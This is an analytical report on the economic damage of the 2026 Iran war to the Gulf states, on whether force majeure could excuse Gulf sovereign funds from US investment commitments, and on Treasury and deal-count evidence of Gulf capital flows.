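Goldman Sachs's March estimates ranked the countries well but were too low on the total damage, mainly because they were for a two-month closure and the disruption has lasted far longer. The IMF's October forecasts for each country are close to Goldman's numbers. But if Goldman was measuring losses against the growth it had expected before the war, this comparison understates how badly things turned out, because the IMF had expected the bloc to grow by more than 4%.

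The IMF cut its Saudi growth forecast by five percentage points between July and October, so it still expected growth of about 1.7% in July. The Houthis entered the war that same month. Their threat to the Red Sea route plausibly explains much of the cut, though the renewed fighting between the United States and Iran would have hurt too.

The Stimson Center incorrectly listed April IMF figures of 1.4% for Saudi Arabia and 1.9% for the UAE as "contractions." The IMF was then forecasting growth in both countries, as Clowes pointed out in *The IMF cuts its 2026 growth forecasts across the Gulf* (2026). Stimson's figures are probably the amounts by which the IMF had lowered its forecasts.

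IMF staff raised Qatar's growth forecast by 1.1 points to −14.5% after a visit to Doha in November. The economy had been 15.7% smaller than a year earlier in the second quarter and 11.8% smaller in the third, so the slump was still very deep but no longer getting worse.

### The $200 billion and $790 billion estimates

On 11 November Allianz Trade published the two figures that now appear most often in accounts of the war's cost: just over $200 billion of damage in the six GCC countries, and $790 billion of losses by 2030. The figures measure different things, though the Brussels Times treated the second as growth in the first when it wrote that the cost would "rise to" $790 billion.

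The $200 billion is physical damage, mainly to energy infrastructure. More than 80 energy facilities were hit, mostly in Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain, about a third of them severely. According to the Stimson Center, the International Energy Agency and Rystad Energy, a research firm, had earlier estimated that repairing over 80 energy facilities in the Arab Gulf states would cost $58 billion. Later strikes and damage to hotels, homes, ports and airports could account for some of the difference. But a gap of more than $140 billion is hard to explain if most of the damage is to energy sites, so the higher figure deserves some caution.

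The $790 billion is lost output, the gap between what the region would have produced from 2026 to 2030 on its pre-war trend and what Allianz Trade now expects it to produce. Allianz Trade puts the loss at a cumulative 5.9% of GDP. That percentage must refer to five years of Gulf output combined, since $790 billion is 5.9% of about $13.4 trillion. The loss would be closer to 30% of a single year's output.

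Adding the two figures would count some losses twice, because a wrecked gas plant is one of the reasons for lower output. Neither figure measures government budget shortfalls. Private companies and households bear part of both losses, and the second figure depends on a guess about how fast the Gulf would have grown in peacetime. The insurer's figure for physical damage is similar to a United Nations estimate from the spring, cited by Arab Center Washington DC, that war-related losses could approach $200 billion. That estimate covered losses in general and was made months earlier, so it does not corroborate the insurer's figure.

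Allianz Trade expects Gulf governments to move spending from megaprojects to security and resilience, and it expects public debt to rise sharply. Both would leave less money for new investments abroad, including those pledged to the US.

### Was there a funding emergency?

In the spring, there was a good case that Gulf governments did not yet need cash from their sovereign wealth funds. Arab Center Washington DC argued that they could still borrow cheaply. When the UAE issued bonds in March, investors bid for far more than it was selling, and it paid only 0.16 percentage points more than the US Treasury does. S&P, a credit-rating agency, affirmed Abu Dhabi's AA rating and cited its "substantial" financial flexibility. Selling foreign assets would also have been costly, because over the past 20 years the funds have moved into property, infrastructure and private companies, which are hard to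 sell quickly at a good price.

The same article argues, however, that lenders and rating agencies were expecting a short war. On 6 March S&P wrote that it expected the threat to Abu Dhabi's infrastructure to "recede after a few weeks". Nine months later the conflict was still going on. Although the UAE could borrow cheaply, it held talks with Washington about a currency swap line, under which the United States would lend it dollars against dirhams.

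But the reply doesn't discredit the ratings, because the agencies repeated their assessments of Qatar long after the hope of a short war had gone. Fitch affirmed its AA rating in September, according to Qatar Living's *Fitch affirms Qatar's credit rating at AA* (2026), and S&P did the same in October. In November Moody's judged that Qatar had the financial buffers to absorb market disruptions, as Alagos reported in *Moody's* (2026). Qatar was the worst hit of the countries that had made pledges, but its high rating indicates that it was in no danger of running out of money in 2026.

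These later judgements still assume a recovery, but they expect it later. S&P expects Qatar's economy to grow by 15% in 2027, and Fitch expects budget surpluses in 2027 and 2028. The IMF's forecast of a regional rebound assumes that the Strait of Hormuz will start to reopen in March 2027 and that conditions will approach normal by October. Jihad Azour, who heads the IMF's Middle East department, said the rebound depends on the conflict easing and trade resuming, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IMF Says 2027 Recovery in Middle East Hinges on Easing Conflict* (2026). Forecasters have postponed the recovery several times and may have to do so again.

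A credit rating measures only how likely a government is to repay its lenders, and a government can protect its rating by cancelling other plans, such as the investments under review. NOTUS reported that by September Qatar had cut funding for government departments and for aid, and three Saudi companies had shelved plans to raise money by selling shares. Andrew Leber, a Tulane University professor, told the outlet that Gulf governments generally had enough in reserve for "a year or two of turbulent times". Reserves of that size would be comfortable if the war ended in 2027, but much less so if it continued at a low level for years.

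The Gulf states also meant to use their reserves to build economies that could survive without oil exports. Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf's plans for life after oil* (2026) argued in December that the war was draining money meant for this transition while speeding up the world's move to electricity, which would make oil revenue fall sooner. On that view, a Gulf finance ministry had good reason to review its foreign commitments even while it could still afford them.

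## Whether force majeure could release a Gulf state from its commitments

A government with good reason to cut its spending still needs a legal ground to stop paying what it owes under a signed contract, and force majeure would rarely have provided one for American investments. Most of the 2025 pledges created no legal obligation, and courts in London and New York seldom excuse a party from paying because its income has fallen. The clause is much more useful to a company that has to produce or deliver something inside the war zone.

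### The test for a force majeure clause

English law governs a large share of commercial contracts in the Gulf (Hakim, Rahman and colleagues, *The Middle East Conflict*, 2026), and New York law is a common choice for American deals. Under both, force majeure protects a party only as far as the contract's wording allows. A court or arbitral tribunal would usually work through five questions.

1. Does the contract contain a force majeure clause?
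2. Does the clause cover the event? Many list war, hostilities or blockades. But some contracts for areas of active conflict deliberately leave war out, so that one party carries the risk, according to Bracewell (2026), a law firm.
3. Did the event prevent the party from performing this particular duty? Under some clauses it is enough that the event hindered or delayed performance.
4. Did the party give notice in time?
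5. Did it take reasonable steps to avoid or limit the effect?

The third question would cause a Gulf investor the most trouble. Monckton Chambers' *The Iran War and English Law* (2026) explains the difference between preventing and hindering with the example of a company selling LNG from Qatar. If the Strait of Hormuz is physically closed, the cargo cannot leave at any price, so the closure prevents delivery. If the strait is open but insurance costs five times as much and the crew refuses to sail, delivery is still possible in theory, so the seller might fail under a clause that says "prevent" but succeed under one that says "hinder". Even a "hinder" clause does not normally cover extra expense alone.

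New York's courts have been strict about excusing performance. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), the operator of a roller-skating rink could not obtain the liability insurance its lease required. The state's highest court refused to excuse the operator because the lease's force majeure clause did not mention insurance or anything similar, and performance was not impossible in the narrow sense the law requires.

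*Urban Archaeology v. 207 East 57th Street* (2009) is closer to the Gulf's position. The lease excused a party that could not perform because of "any cause whatsoever" beyond its control, but the court held that the clause did not cover a party's financial hardship in an economic downturn, as Withers' *Force majeure and the Iran conflict* (2026) explains. Lawyers for a Gulf state could reply that a recession is an ordinary business risk, whereas many clauses name war expressly. They would still have to show that the war prevented payment, and a fund that owns hundreds of billions of dollars of assets can usually pay.

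English courts also look closely at what caused a party's failure to perform. In *Seadrill v. Tullow* (2018), the oil company Tullow tried to end its contract for a drilling rig off Ghana after an international tribunal's order halted new drilling in one field. Tullow lost because it also lacked the government approval it needed to use the rig in another field, and the clause did not cover that problem. Dhankhar concludes from the case, in *The Hormuz Effect*, that when a failure has several causes, the force majeure event must be the effective cause.

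*Classic Maritime v. Limbungan* (2019) led to a similar result. A dam collapse in Brazil had cut off a supply of iron ore, but the company that was supposed to ship the ore would have defaulted anyway, so it could not use the disaster as an excuse. This reasoning would weaken the force majeure claim of any Gulf investor that was already behind on a binding commitment in February 2026. Some may have been, because the 2025 pledges far exceeded what the Gulf funds normally invest.

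Force majeure notice periods can be very short. FIDIC contracts, which are standard forms for construction projects, require notice within 14 days of a party becoming aware of the event. For a party affected from the first day of the war, the deadline fell in mid-March. Monckton Chambers advised everyone with an affected contract to review it immediately and send precautionary notices, but warned that a wrong or premature declaration could be a serious breach. Checking contracts in the first week of a war was therefore standard legal practice, and the timing of the review fits a precaution well, whatever the motive for the leak.

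### Was the war foreseeable?

Many clauses cover only events that the parties could not have foreseen when they signed. Israel and Iran fought a twelve-day war in June 2025, and Dhankhar argues that for contracts signed after it, the other side may say that more fighting was a foreseeable risk. Hakim and colleagues use a later cutoff, 28 February 2026, and think that contracts signed before then probably meet this requirement.

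The choice of date matters for the American deals. The Emirati framework and the pledges from Trump's tour came shortly before the June 2025 war, but Saudi Arabia raised its pledge that November, and any contracts to carry out the increase would be later.

The later date seems right for the closure of the strait, which stayed open throughout the June war. It is less convincing for attacks on Gulf territory, because Iran fired missiles at the American base in Qatar that June. Contracts signed after 28 February, which would include Qatar's investments since the war began, are in the weakest position.

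### The Gulf civil codes

Under Gulf civil codes, a party can get relief even if its contract has no force majeure clause. Force majeure ends a duty that has become impossible to perform. The codes also recognise hardship, which allows a judge to reduce a duty to a reasonable level when a change of circumstances has made it far more burdensome but still possible to perform.

| | Hardship | Force majeure | Law |
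|---|---|---|---|
| **Saudi Arabia** | Article 97 | Article 110 | Civil Transactions Law |
| **UAE** | Article 224 | Article 236 | Federal Decree-Law 25/2025 |
| **Qatar** | Article 171(2) | Article 188 | Law 22 of 2004 |
| **Kuwait** | Article 198 | Articles 214 and 215 | Civil Code |

The Emirati article numbers come from King & Spalding's *A New Code Contract Concerns*, and most of the others come from Chambers' *Force Majeure or Hardship*. Chambers gives only Article 214 for Kuwait, but Al Tamimi's *How COVID-19 is characterised under Kuwait law* quotes the rule for two-sided contracts from Article 215. Randeniya, Bandara and colleagues confirm in *The New UAE Civil Code* that the UAE's new code took effect on 1 June 2026. The old code still applied when the review began in March, and its equivalent provisions were Articles 249 and 273.

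Hardship looks like the better argument for a government that is short of money but can still pay. Under the Emirati rule, the event must be exceptional, unforeseeable and general (affecting more than one party). A war across the whole region is general. But the event must also make performance extremely burdensome, and a single payment is unlikely to burden an Emirati fund that much if its liquid assets are worth many times the amount. Kuwait's fund would have the same difficulty. Saudi Arabia, with fewer reserves, would have a somewhat better case.

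In the UAE, the parties cannot exclude hardship relief by contract, according to Mayer Brown's *Examining the New UAE Civil Code* (2026). But this rule applies only when Emirati law governs the contract, which an American private equity fund would rarely accept. There is also little precedent in Saudi Arabia, where speakers on the legal podcast Law Update knew of no published ruling that applied force majeure to a banking or financing contract.

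A party that asks for relief cannot always stop paying in the meantime. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, model contract rules that many international contracts adopt, a party in hardship can request a renegotiation but must keep performing during the talks, according to Hogan Lovells' *The effects of the war in Iran on energy contracts*.

### What a state can plead under international law

States have separate defences for obligations they owe one another, such as those in a treaty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set these out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Force majeure applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes performance "materially impossible". According to the commission's commentary, an economic crisis that merely makes performance harder does not qualify. A state can also plead necessity, but only if breaking the obligation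 is the sole way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger.

Ottoman Turkey invoked force majeure in a dispute over its late payment of compensation to Russia. In 1912 an arbitral tribunal accepted that force majeure could in principle excuse a state's failure to pay, but found it an exaggeration to say that paying about six million francs would have endangered the empire. Gulf states with top credit ratings would find it even harder to argue that honoring a US investment commitment threatened their survival.

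These defences would probably never arise over the American investments. A sovereign wealth fund's contract with an American company is commercial, so whether the fund must pay depends on the law that governs the contract.

### QatarEnergy's declaration

The energy companies that declared force majeure in March 2026 had much stronger cases. QatarEnergy's was the most important. On 2 March, Iranian drones hit two of its industrial sites, Ras Laffan and Mesaieed, and the company stopped producing LNG, according to Reed Smith's *Gulf conflict* (2026). The Peninsula's *QatarEnergy issues force majeure notice to LNG buyers* (2026) reports that it declared force majeure to the affected buyers two days later.

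Within days of the declaration, Shell, which buys Qatari LNG and resells it, declared force majeure to its own customers, three sources told Reuters, according to Profit's *Shell declares force majeure to clients who buy Qatari LNG, sources say* (2026). Shell's claim would have to pass the test separately. Shell is the world's largest LNG trader and can often find gas elsewhere, so its claim would depend largely on whether its contracts specified Qatari gas.

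QatarEnergy's claim was strong on most of the five questions. Military attacks are a standard force majeure event, the company gave notice quickly, and it had no other export route. At first, a buyer could have argued that the company had shut its plant out of caution, since Reed Smith describes the suspension as "for security reasons". That argument became much weaker later in March, when missiles knocked out about 17% of QatarEnergy's export capacity. On 24 March the company declared force majeure on some long-term contracts with customers in Italy, Belgium, South Korea and China, according to Arab News' *QatarEnergy says it needs to declare force majeure on some LNG contracts* (2026).

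By the end of August the war had cut Qatar's LNG exports by 96%, from 509 cargoes in the same months of 2025 to 18, according to figures in MarineLink's *Qatar Extends LNG Force Majeure to Edison, Some Asian Clients* (2026). Gas flows recovered to about a third of pre-war levels in October. A partial recovery can cause new arguments because the seller has to decide which customers get the gas. Dhankhar expects most disputes to be about this kind of partial performance.

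QatarEnergy has also lost a customer because of the declaration. On 10 November the Polish energy company Orlen ended a contract that was due to run until 2034 and that it valued at €570 million for this year. Orlen was the first buyer to do this, according to gCaptain's *Qatar Loses First LNG Customer Since War Disrupted Flows* (2026). The article explains that prolonged use of a force majeure clause typically gives the other party a right to end the contract. Orlen may have welcomed the chance, since the contract was one of the most expensive of its kind. It kept a second Qatari contract with a different pricing formula.

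DLA Piper's *LNG disputes emerge after disruption at Ras Laffan, Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes legal claims arising from the outage. There is no public record of an arbitration challenging QatarEnergy's declaration itself, but arbitrations between gas companies are usually confidential. The declaration remains in force. Qatar's energy minister, Saad al-Kaabi, said on 5 December that the company would keep extending it depending on shipping conditions in the strait, according to Asian Oil and Gas' *QatarEnergy's North Field West Expansion Faces Hormuz-Related Setback* (2026).

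Kuwait Petroleum Corporation declared force majeure on 7 March according to Hogan Lovells, or 8 March according to Al Tamimi (2026). In Bahrain, the energy company Bapco and the aluminium producer Alba did the same, according to Charles Russell Speechlys. The war obstructed these companies' deliveries of goods, whereas a Gulf investor in the United States has to send money, and the banks are open.

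### Four kinds of commitment

The test gives quite different results for the different commitments that the review might have covered. The four examples below are hypothetical.

| Commitment | What the Gulf side owes | Would force majeure help? |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment pledge to the US government** | Usually nothing enforceable | There is no need for it |
| **$1 billion capital commitment, $400 million paid** | Another $600 million when the manager calls for it | Almost certainly not |
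| **Sports sponsorship** | Fees over several years | Only if the war stops the event itself |
| **Construction contract in the Gulf** | Access to the site and payment for the work | Yes, but mostly the contractor |

#### The pledge

A state needs no legal excuse to drop a non-binding pledge, but a public promise can occasionally bind a state under international law. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because it found that France had intended to be bound by them. It would be hard to show such an intention for a pledge of a round sum over ten years, with no schedule and much of the spending unspecified.

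The pledges include some binding contracts. If Qatar Airways has signed a firm order for Boeing jets, it must meet the terms of that order, even if the $1.2 trillion "exchange" around it creates no duty. To invoke a force majeure clause in the order, the airline would have to explain why having fewer passengers prevented it from paying.

#### The capital commitment

Suppose a Gulf fund has promised $1 billion to an American private equity fund and paid in $400 million, and the manager now calls for another $100 million. The war has not stopped the Gulf fund from making a bank transfer, and lower oil income at home is the kind of financial difficulty that failed as an excuse in *Urban Archaeology*. Withers notes that contracts often exclude payments from force majeure.

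The penalties for missing a call are typically severe. The agreement may allow the manager to charge interest, remove the investor's voting rights or take part of its stake, often as much as half. If the stake is still worth $400 million, losing half would cost the Gulf fund $200 million, twice the payment it was trying to avoid.

The Gulf fund would do much better to sell its stake to another investor. At a 10% discount, it would lose $40 million, and the buyer would normally take on the remaining $600 million of calls. The manager would have to approve the sale, and discounts can be much larger when many investors are selling at once. Even at a 40% discount, the Gulf fund would lose $160 million and be free of the whole commitment.

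#### The sponsorship

A Gulf airline that sponsors a European football club is in much the same position as the private equity investor, because the team still plays with the airline's name on its shirts and the airline can still pay.

A sponsor of a race in the Gulf has a better argument if the war forces the organisers to cancel it. English law has a separate doctrine, frustration, for contracts that an unexpected event has made pointless or impossible to perform. In a 1903 case, a man had rented rooms overlooking the route of Edward VII's coronation procession, and the court held that he did not have to pay the rent because the procession was postponed when the king fell ill.

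In a more recent American case, *JN Contemporary Art v. Phillips* (2022), an auction house had guaranteed a seller at least $5 million for a painting, then ended the agreement when pandemic restrictions stopped it from holding the auction as planned. A federal appeals court, applying New York law, held that the force majeure clause allowed this. A duty to pay can therefore end if it depends on an event that the disaster prevents. For a sponsorship lasting several years, this would probably excuse one season's fee and leave the rest of the contract in place.

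#### The construction contract

Force majeure matters most for work inside the Gulf. Hadef & Partners' *Protecting your position* notes that FIDIC contracts list war as a qualifying event "whether war is declared or not". A missile strike on the site would clearly qualify. A delay in supplies is harder to claim for, because the contractor has to show that the war prevented the work. The claim may fail if the contractor could have brought the materials in by a longer and more expensive route. Some contracts also require the event to happen in the country where the work is done.

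North Field West, one of Qatar's gas expansion projects, faces a delay of this kind. Al-Kaabi said on 5 December that construction would be late because critical equipment could not get through the strait.

But in a contract like this, the Gulf government or a company it owns is usually the customer. The clause gives the contractor more time, and the customer loses its right to charge penalties for lateness. FIDIC's standard terms do not excuse the customer from paying. Some negotiated contracts also give the contractor extra money for delays caused by war, so the state could end up paying more.

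The state's best chance of getting out is to terminate after a long stoppage. Under the standard FIDIC terms, either side can do this if the event stops substantially all the work for 84 days in a row, or for more than 140 days in total. The customer then pays for the work done so far but not for the rest. By December the war had lasted more than nine months, so some projects may well have passed one of these limits. A Gulf government that wanted to use force majeure to save money would therefore have had more opportunities at home than in the United States.

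### Could a government ban its own funds from paying?

A Gulf government could also ban its sovereign wealth fund from sending money abroad. The fund could then claim force majeure, arguing that government action had prevented it from paying.

In *Czarnikow v. Rolimpex* (1978), a Polish state trading company had sold sugar to foreign buyers when Poland's government banned sugar exports after a poor harvest. Britain's highest court held that the company could claim force majeure because of the ban, even though the state owned it, because the company was legally separate from the government and had not arranged the ban itself.

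A Gulf fund would find it harder to show that separation. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, for example, chairs the Public Investment Fund, so an American partner would argue that the same people had made the rule and benefited from it. The place of payment would also be a problem, because English law can excuse a payment that is illegal where the payer has to make it, but a Saudi ban would not make a transfer illegal in New York. In *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust* (1989), an English court ordered an American bank to repay a deposit due in London even though US sanctions prohibited the payment, as Monckton Chambers explains.

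The economic damage from restricting money sent abroad would probably be worse than any legal penalty. Restrictions would frighten the foreign investors and lenders that the Gulf states need, and put pressure on the currencies that most of these governments peg to the dollar.

### Enforcement

An American company that won its case might still have trouble collecting. Foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits, but American and British law make an exception for commercial dealings, and a private equity investment would normally count as one. Seizing assets is harder, because a creditor generally has to find property the debtor uses for commercial purposes, and central bank reserves have special protection. Courts also usually treat a state and its fund as separate, so a creditor with a judgment against one cannot automatically seize the other's assets.

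The Gulf funds are more exposed to enforcement than most state investors because they own so much in the United States. A creditor of the Public Investment Fund could easily identify assets there to pursue. The manager of a private equity fund may not need a court, since it already holds the investor's $400 million.

Most managers hope to raise more Gulf money for their next funds, so they would rather avoid a dispute and would have good commercial reasons to agree if a Gulf investor asked for a few months' delay. Force majeure would be a poor choice for an investor that could get the same delay by asking, and invoking it publicly would suggest that the investor was in serious trouble.

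No Gulf state is publicly known to have invoked force majeure against a US investment commitment, though a notice sent under a private contract could have stayed secret. The law gave Gulf investors little reason to try, and those that wanted to save cash could slow new investments or sell existing ones without a legal excuse.

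## Whether Gulf money left the United States

Some Gulf money did leave the United States. In the first months of the war, Saudi and Emirati investors sold about $34 billion more of American financial assets than they bought. But Gulf sovereign wealth funds also put almost half of their new investments in the first half of 2026 into the United States, and no government announced it was cancelling a pledge to Washington. Saudi Arabia pulled back most clearly, but much of what it cut was already under review before the war.

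### The Treasury's figures

Banks, brokers and custodians in the United States report what they hold for foreigners, and the US Treasury publishes the totals by country. For Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kuwait, the monthly data cover shares, bonds and bank deposits, whether the owner is a central bank, a sovereign wealth fund, a company or a private person. The Treasury publishes no equally complete monthly data for Qatar.

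The value of a country's holdings can rise because investors buy more or because prices go up. Callen separated these two effects for the period since the war began.

| | Net sales of US assets | Value of holdings |
|---|---|---|
| **Saudi Arabia** | $19 billion | Price gains made up for only part of the sales |
| **UAE** | $15 billion | Rose slightly, because price gains outweighed the sales |
| **Kuwait** | None reported | Rose by $40 billion, largely through price gains |

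Anyone who looked only at the last column would conclude that the UAE had been adding to its American investments.

Callen does not say in which month his sales totals end. He describes Saudi trading in March and April, and his trade figures run to May, so the totals probably cover two or three months. The Treasury updates the data monthly, but the spring figures don't show whether the selling continued after the fighting resumed in July.

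The sales amounted to less than 3% of the $1.3 trillion in US securities that GCC investors held in June 2025. Callen calls them modest and expects them to be a "bump in the road". The war seems to have sped up selling that had already begun. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the three countries sold slightly more than they bought, and their holdings grew by $114 billion only because prices rose. So while Saudi Arabia and the UAE were promising Washington enormous sums, Gulf investors were not adding to their American portfolios, at least as the Treasury measures them.

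Some of the money only moved from one type of US asset to another. Saudi investors bought short-term Treasury securities in February and switched back into shares in March and April, which accounts for most of the fall in the Gulf's short-term holdings. Bahrain is more worrying because its short-term American holdings have shrunk by over a third since February and its central bank's reserves have also fallen.

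The data have two large gaps. They miss Gulf purchases and sales made through offshore centres such as the Cayman Islands and leave out foreign direct investment, meaning stakes that give the owner lasting influence over a business. A separate US agency counts those stakes, and Callen found little new direct investment from the Gulf in 2025.

### Global SWF's deal counts

Global SWF, which adds up individual deals by state-owned funds, counted $53.9 billion of Gulf investment in 108 deals in the first half of 2026, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). Almost half went to the United States and 17% to China. *Gulf sovereign funds defy war uncertainty with record first-half investments* (Khan, 2026) describes the money as "committed", so the funds may not have paid all of it yet.

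This was a fast pace. In the first nine months of 2025, sovereign funds across the Middle East and North Africa had invested $56.3 billion in 97 deals, over a third of it in the US, according to Salaam Gateway's *Abu Dhabi dominates MENA sovereign wealth fund spending*.

Martin's *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (2026) reported in October that Global SWF expected the funds to invest $136 billion over the full year. To reach that total, they would have to invest $82 billion in the second half, about 50% more than in the first. That is possible, since Mubadala, the most active fund, had invested $15.2 billion by mid-year and $26.2 billion by early October. But a single large deal can change a year's total. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) committed $36.2 billion in 2025, mostly for its part in buying the American video-game company Electronic Arts, according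 to The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026).

Martin writes that the forecast $136 billion would make 2026 the second-busiest year on record, but The Star gave a lower figure, $126 billion for 2025, and called that the record. Global SWF may have raised its 2025 figure later, or the two totals may cover different funds. These figures are therefore a weak basis for judging whether 2026 sets a record.

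The shift towards America also began before the war and isn't confined to the Gulf. *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), a review by the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, puts the US share of disclosed investment by such funds at about 28% in 2021 and over 41% in 2025.

The figures for the war months alone are more useful than a half-year total, which includes two months of peace. The five biggest Gulf spenders invested almost $26 billion in March, April and May, a faster pace than their average over the previous five years, according to Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026). The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, published Global SWF's breakdown by fund.

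| Fund | Developed markets | Emerging markets |
|---|---|---|
| **Mubadala (UAE)** | $5.6 billion | $0.33 billion |
| **Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (UAE)** | $1.58 billion | $3.32 billion |
| **L'imad (UAE)** | $1.42 billion | $1.15 billion |
| **PIF (Saudi Arabia)** | $2.43 billion | $6.1 billion |
| **Qatar Investment Authority** | $3.39 billion | $0.06 billion |
| **Total** | $14.4 billion | $11 billion |

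Even if every developed-market deal in the table was American, these funds put at most about $14.4 billion into the United States in the first three months of the war. The American share of the half-year total was around $26 billion, so at least $11 billion must have been invested before the war or in June, or have come from other Gulf funds.

### How both can be true

A deal count adds up purchases without subtracting sales. Suppose a Gulf fund sells $10 billion of US government bonds held in its own name, spends $7 billion of the proceeds on a stake in an American company through a Cayman Islands subsidiary, and brings the other $3 billion home. The Treasury would record a $10 billion sale by the Gulf country and a $7 billion purchase by the Cayman Islands. Global SWF would record a $7 billion investment in the United States, even though a net $3 billion had left.

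The sellers and the buyers may also be different investors. A central bank or a private investor can sell American bonds in the same week that a sovereign wealth fund signs an American deal.

A rough comparison of the two sources suggests that more Saudi and Emirati money left the United States in the spring than arrived. Saudi investors sold a net $19 billion of US assets, while PIF's new deals in all developed markets came to $2.43 billion. Emirati investors sold a net $15 billion, while the three Abu Dhabi funds made at most $8.6 billion of new American deals. The periods may not match exactly, and purchases through offshore companies or payments for deals from earlier years could change the result.

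The Electronic Arts purchase is a large payment of that kind. Global SWF counted it in 2025, but PIF still held $5.1 billion of the company's listed shares at the end of March 2026, according to EnterpriseAM, a business news service. MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi PIF Discloses $26B Stake in SpaceX* reported that PIF has since completed the acquisition, so the deal must have closed during the war. Saudi investors might have sold other American assets to help pay for it, though no published figure links such sales to the purchase.

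### Delays and deals that never began

Neither the Treasury's data nor Global SWF's would show an investment that a fund decided against before it was announced. This is a serious gap because Aka predicted in March that governments would start by slowing new commitments.

Large deals also take months to negotiate, so the funds had probably begun work on many of the spring's deals before the war. PIF, Mubadala and the Qatar Investment Authority invested almost $25 billion in the first quarter, but Semafor described their strategy after that as "far murkier". Mubadala invested faster over the summer, which is some evidence against a delayed slowdown, though only for that fund.

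Both counts also leave out trade, which made up a large part of the 2025 pledges. American goods exports to the GCC had grown by over 20% in the year to February 2026. From March to May they were 30% lower than a year earlier, according to Callen, with falls ranging from 22% for the UAE to 70% for Bahrain. This was largely because ships could not get through the Strait of Hormuz. A country could therefore fall behind on a promise to buy American goods without having decided to buy less.

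### The UAE

The UAE has published the most confident account of its progress, but few numbers that an outsider could check. A year after Trump's visit, Semafor reported that the US-UAE Business Council, which promotes business between the two countries, had counted more than $100 billion of announced investment and trade deals between them and concluded that the UAE was "executing on its pledges". Announced deals may not lead to payments for years, if at all. Even if the $100 billion consisted entirely of Emirati investment in the United States, it would be well below the $140 billion a year that the ten-year framework implies.

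Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the Emirati official who runs Mubadala and set up the framework with US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, went further in June. "We are exceeding commitments we made to the US one year ago," he said after the two men met in Washington, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). The embassy added that a progress report showed the UAE "significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets", but gave neither the targets nor the amount invested.

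The claim could be true if the first-year target was low. A low target would be reasonable, since ten-year programmes often start slowly, but beating it would be weak evidence that the UAE will reach $1.4 trillion. Al Mubarak and Lutnick were also reviewing their own agreement, and both had reasons to call it a success.

The examples in the embassy's statement are at very different stages. Emirates Global Aluminium is still "advancing plans" for its Oklahoma smelter. The 5-gigawatt AI campus is in Abu Dhabi rather than the United States. The statement cites $31.4 billion in American goods exports to the UAE in 2025. If ordinary trade counts towards the framework, exports at that level would supply more than a fifth of its yearly average without any new Emirati investment.

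Global SWF's figures offer a rough outside check. Abu Dhabi's funds took part in about half of all deals by Gulf state funds in the first half of the year. If they also made half of the American investments, they invested about $13 billion there in six months, compared with the $70 billion needed to meet the pledge at an even pace. The estimate leaves out Emirati companies such as the oil producer ADNOC, so the true figure could be considerably higher, but it would have to be about five times higher to match that pace.

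The UAE kept investing in America, as its officials had said it would, but probably at far less than $140 billion a year. Its funds also behaved differently. Mubadala's portfolio of US-listed shares grew by 25% in the first quarter, to $20.5 billion, while the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority favoured China and other emerging markets after the war began. L'imad, a newer fund chaired by Abu Dhabi's crown prince, planned to spend billions on ports outside the Strait of Hormuz, according to AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority could not easily do the same, because it has almost no investments at home.

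Semafor suggested that leaving OPEC, the oil exporters' group that sets production limits, would let the UAE pump more oil and invest the proceeds abroad. But with the strait mostly closed, the UAE would first need a way to get the extra oil to its customers.

### Saudi Arabia

In April 2026 PIF adopted a five-year strategy that puts about 80% of its $925 billion portfolio into Saudi Arabia and 20% abroad. The National (2026) reported that the foreign share had peaked at 30%. At the portfolio's current size, the new share would be about $185 billion for all foreign investments. The kingdom's pledge to the United States is almost $1 trillion, more than PIF's entire portfolio. Other Saudi buyers, such as the defence ministry, would have to supply most of it.

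People who followed Saudi finances doubted well before the war that the kingdom would deliver all the investment it had pledged. In May 2025 Maya Senussi of Oxford Economics told Fortune (2025) that the original $600 billion would "likely only partly materialise" within four years, given low energy prices and the cost of the kingdom's domestic development programme. By January 2026, Jewish Insider (2026) was reporting that foreign-policy experts had similar doubts about the larger pledge. In another article, written when oil was cheap, Callen added that neighbouring countries would probably ask Riyadh for financial help too.

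PIF had also been reducing its American shareholdings for years. The US-listed shares it must disclose each quarter fell in value from $56.7 billion at the end of 2021 to $12 billion in March 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, it sold all its shares in almost a dozen companies, including Pinterest, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi PIF's US Stock Holdings Decline to 2021 Low* (2025). Most of the decline came before the war, and the holdings fell by less than $1 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

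Changes in the totals in these filings do not always mean that PIF bought or sold shares. Part of the fall in late 2025 happened because PIF moved its stake in Take-Two, another video-game company, to a subsidiary. Arab News' *Saudi Public Investment Fund cuts US equity holdings to $12.9bn* explained that it had not sold the shares. The total then more than tripled to $37.9 billion at the end of June 2026, of which $26 billion was a stake in SpaceX, which had listed its shares that month. This rise does not necessarily reflect wartime buying, because the filings cover only listed shares and an older private stake would have appeared all at once. Without SpaceX, the total was still about $12 billion.

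The official who spoke to the Financial Times in March had warned that sports sponsorships might suffer, and in Saudi Arabia they did within two months. In late April PIF announced that it would stop funding LIV Golf, the breakaway tour on which it had spent about $5 billion, after the 2026 season. DW, the German broadcaster, quoted the fund as saying that the required investment was "no longer consistent with the current phase of PIF's investment strategy". DW also reported that the kingdom had ended a snooker tournament two years into a ten-year deal, withdrawn funding from women's tennis, and given up plans to host the 2035 Rugby World Cup and the 2029 Asian Winter Games.

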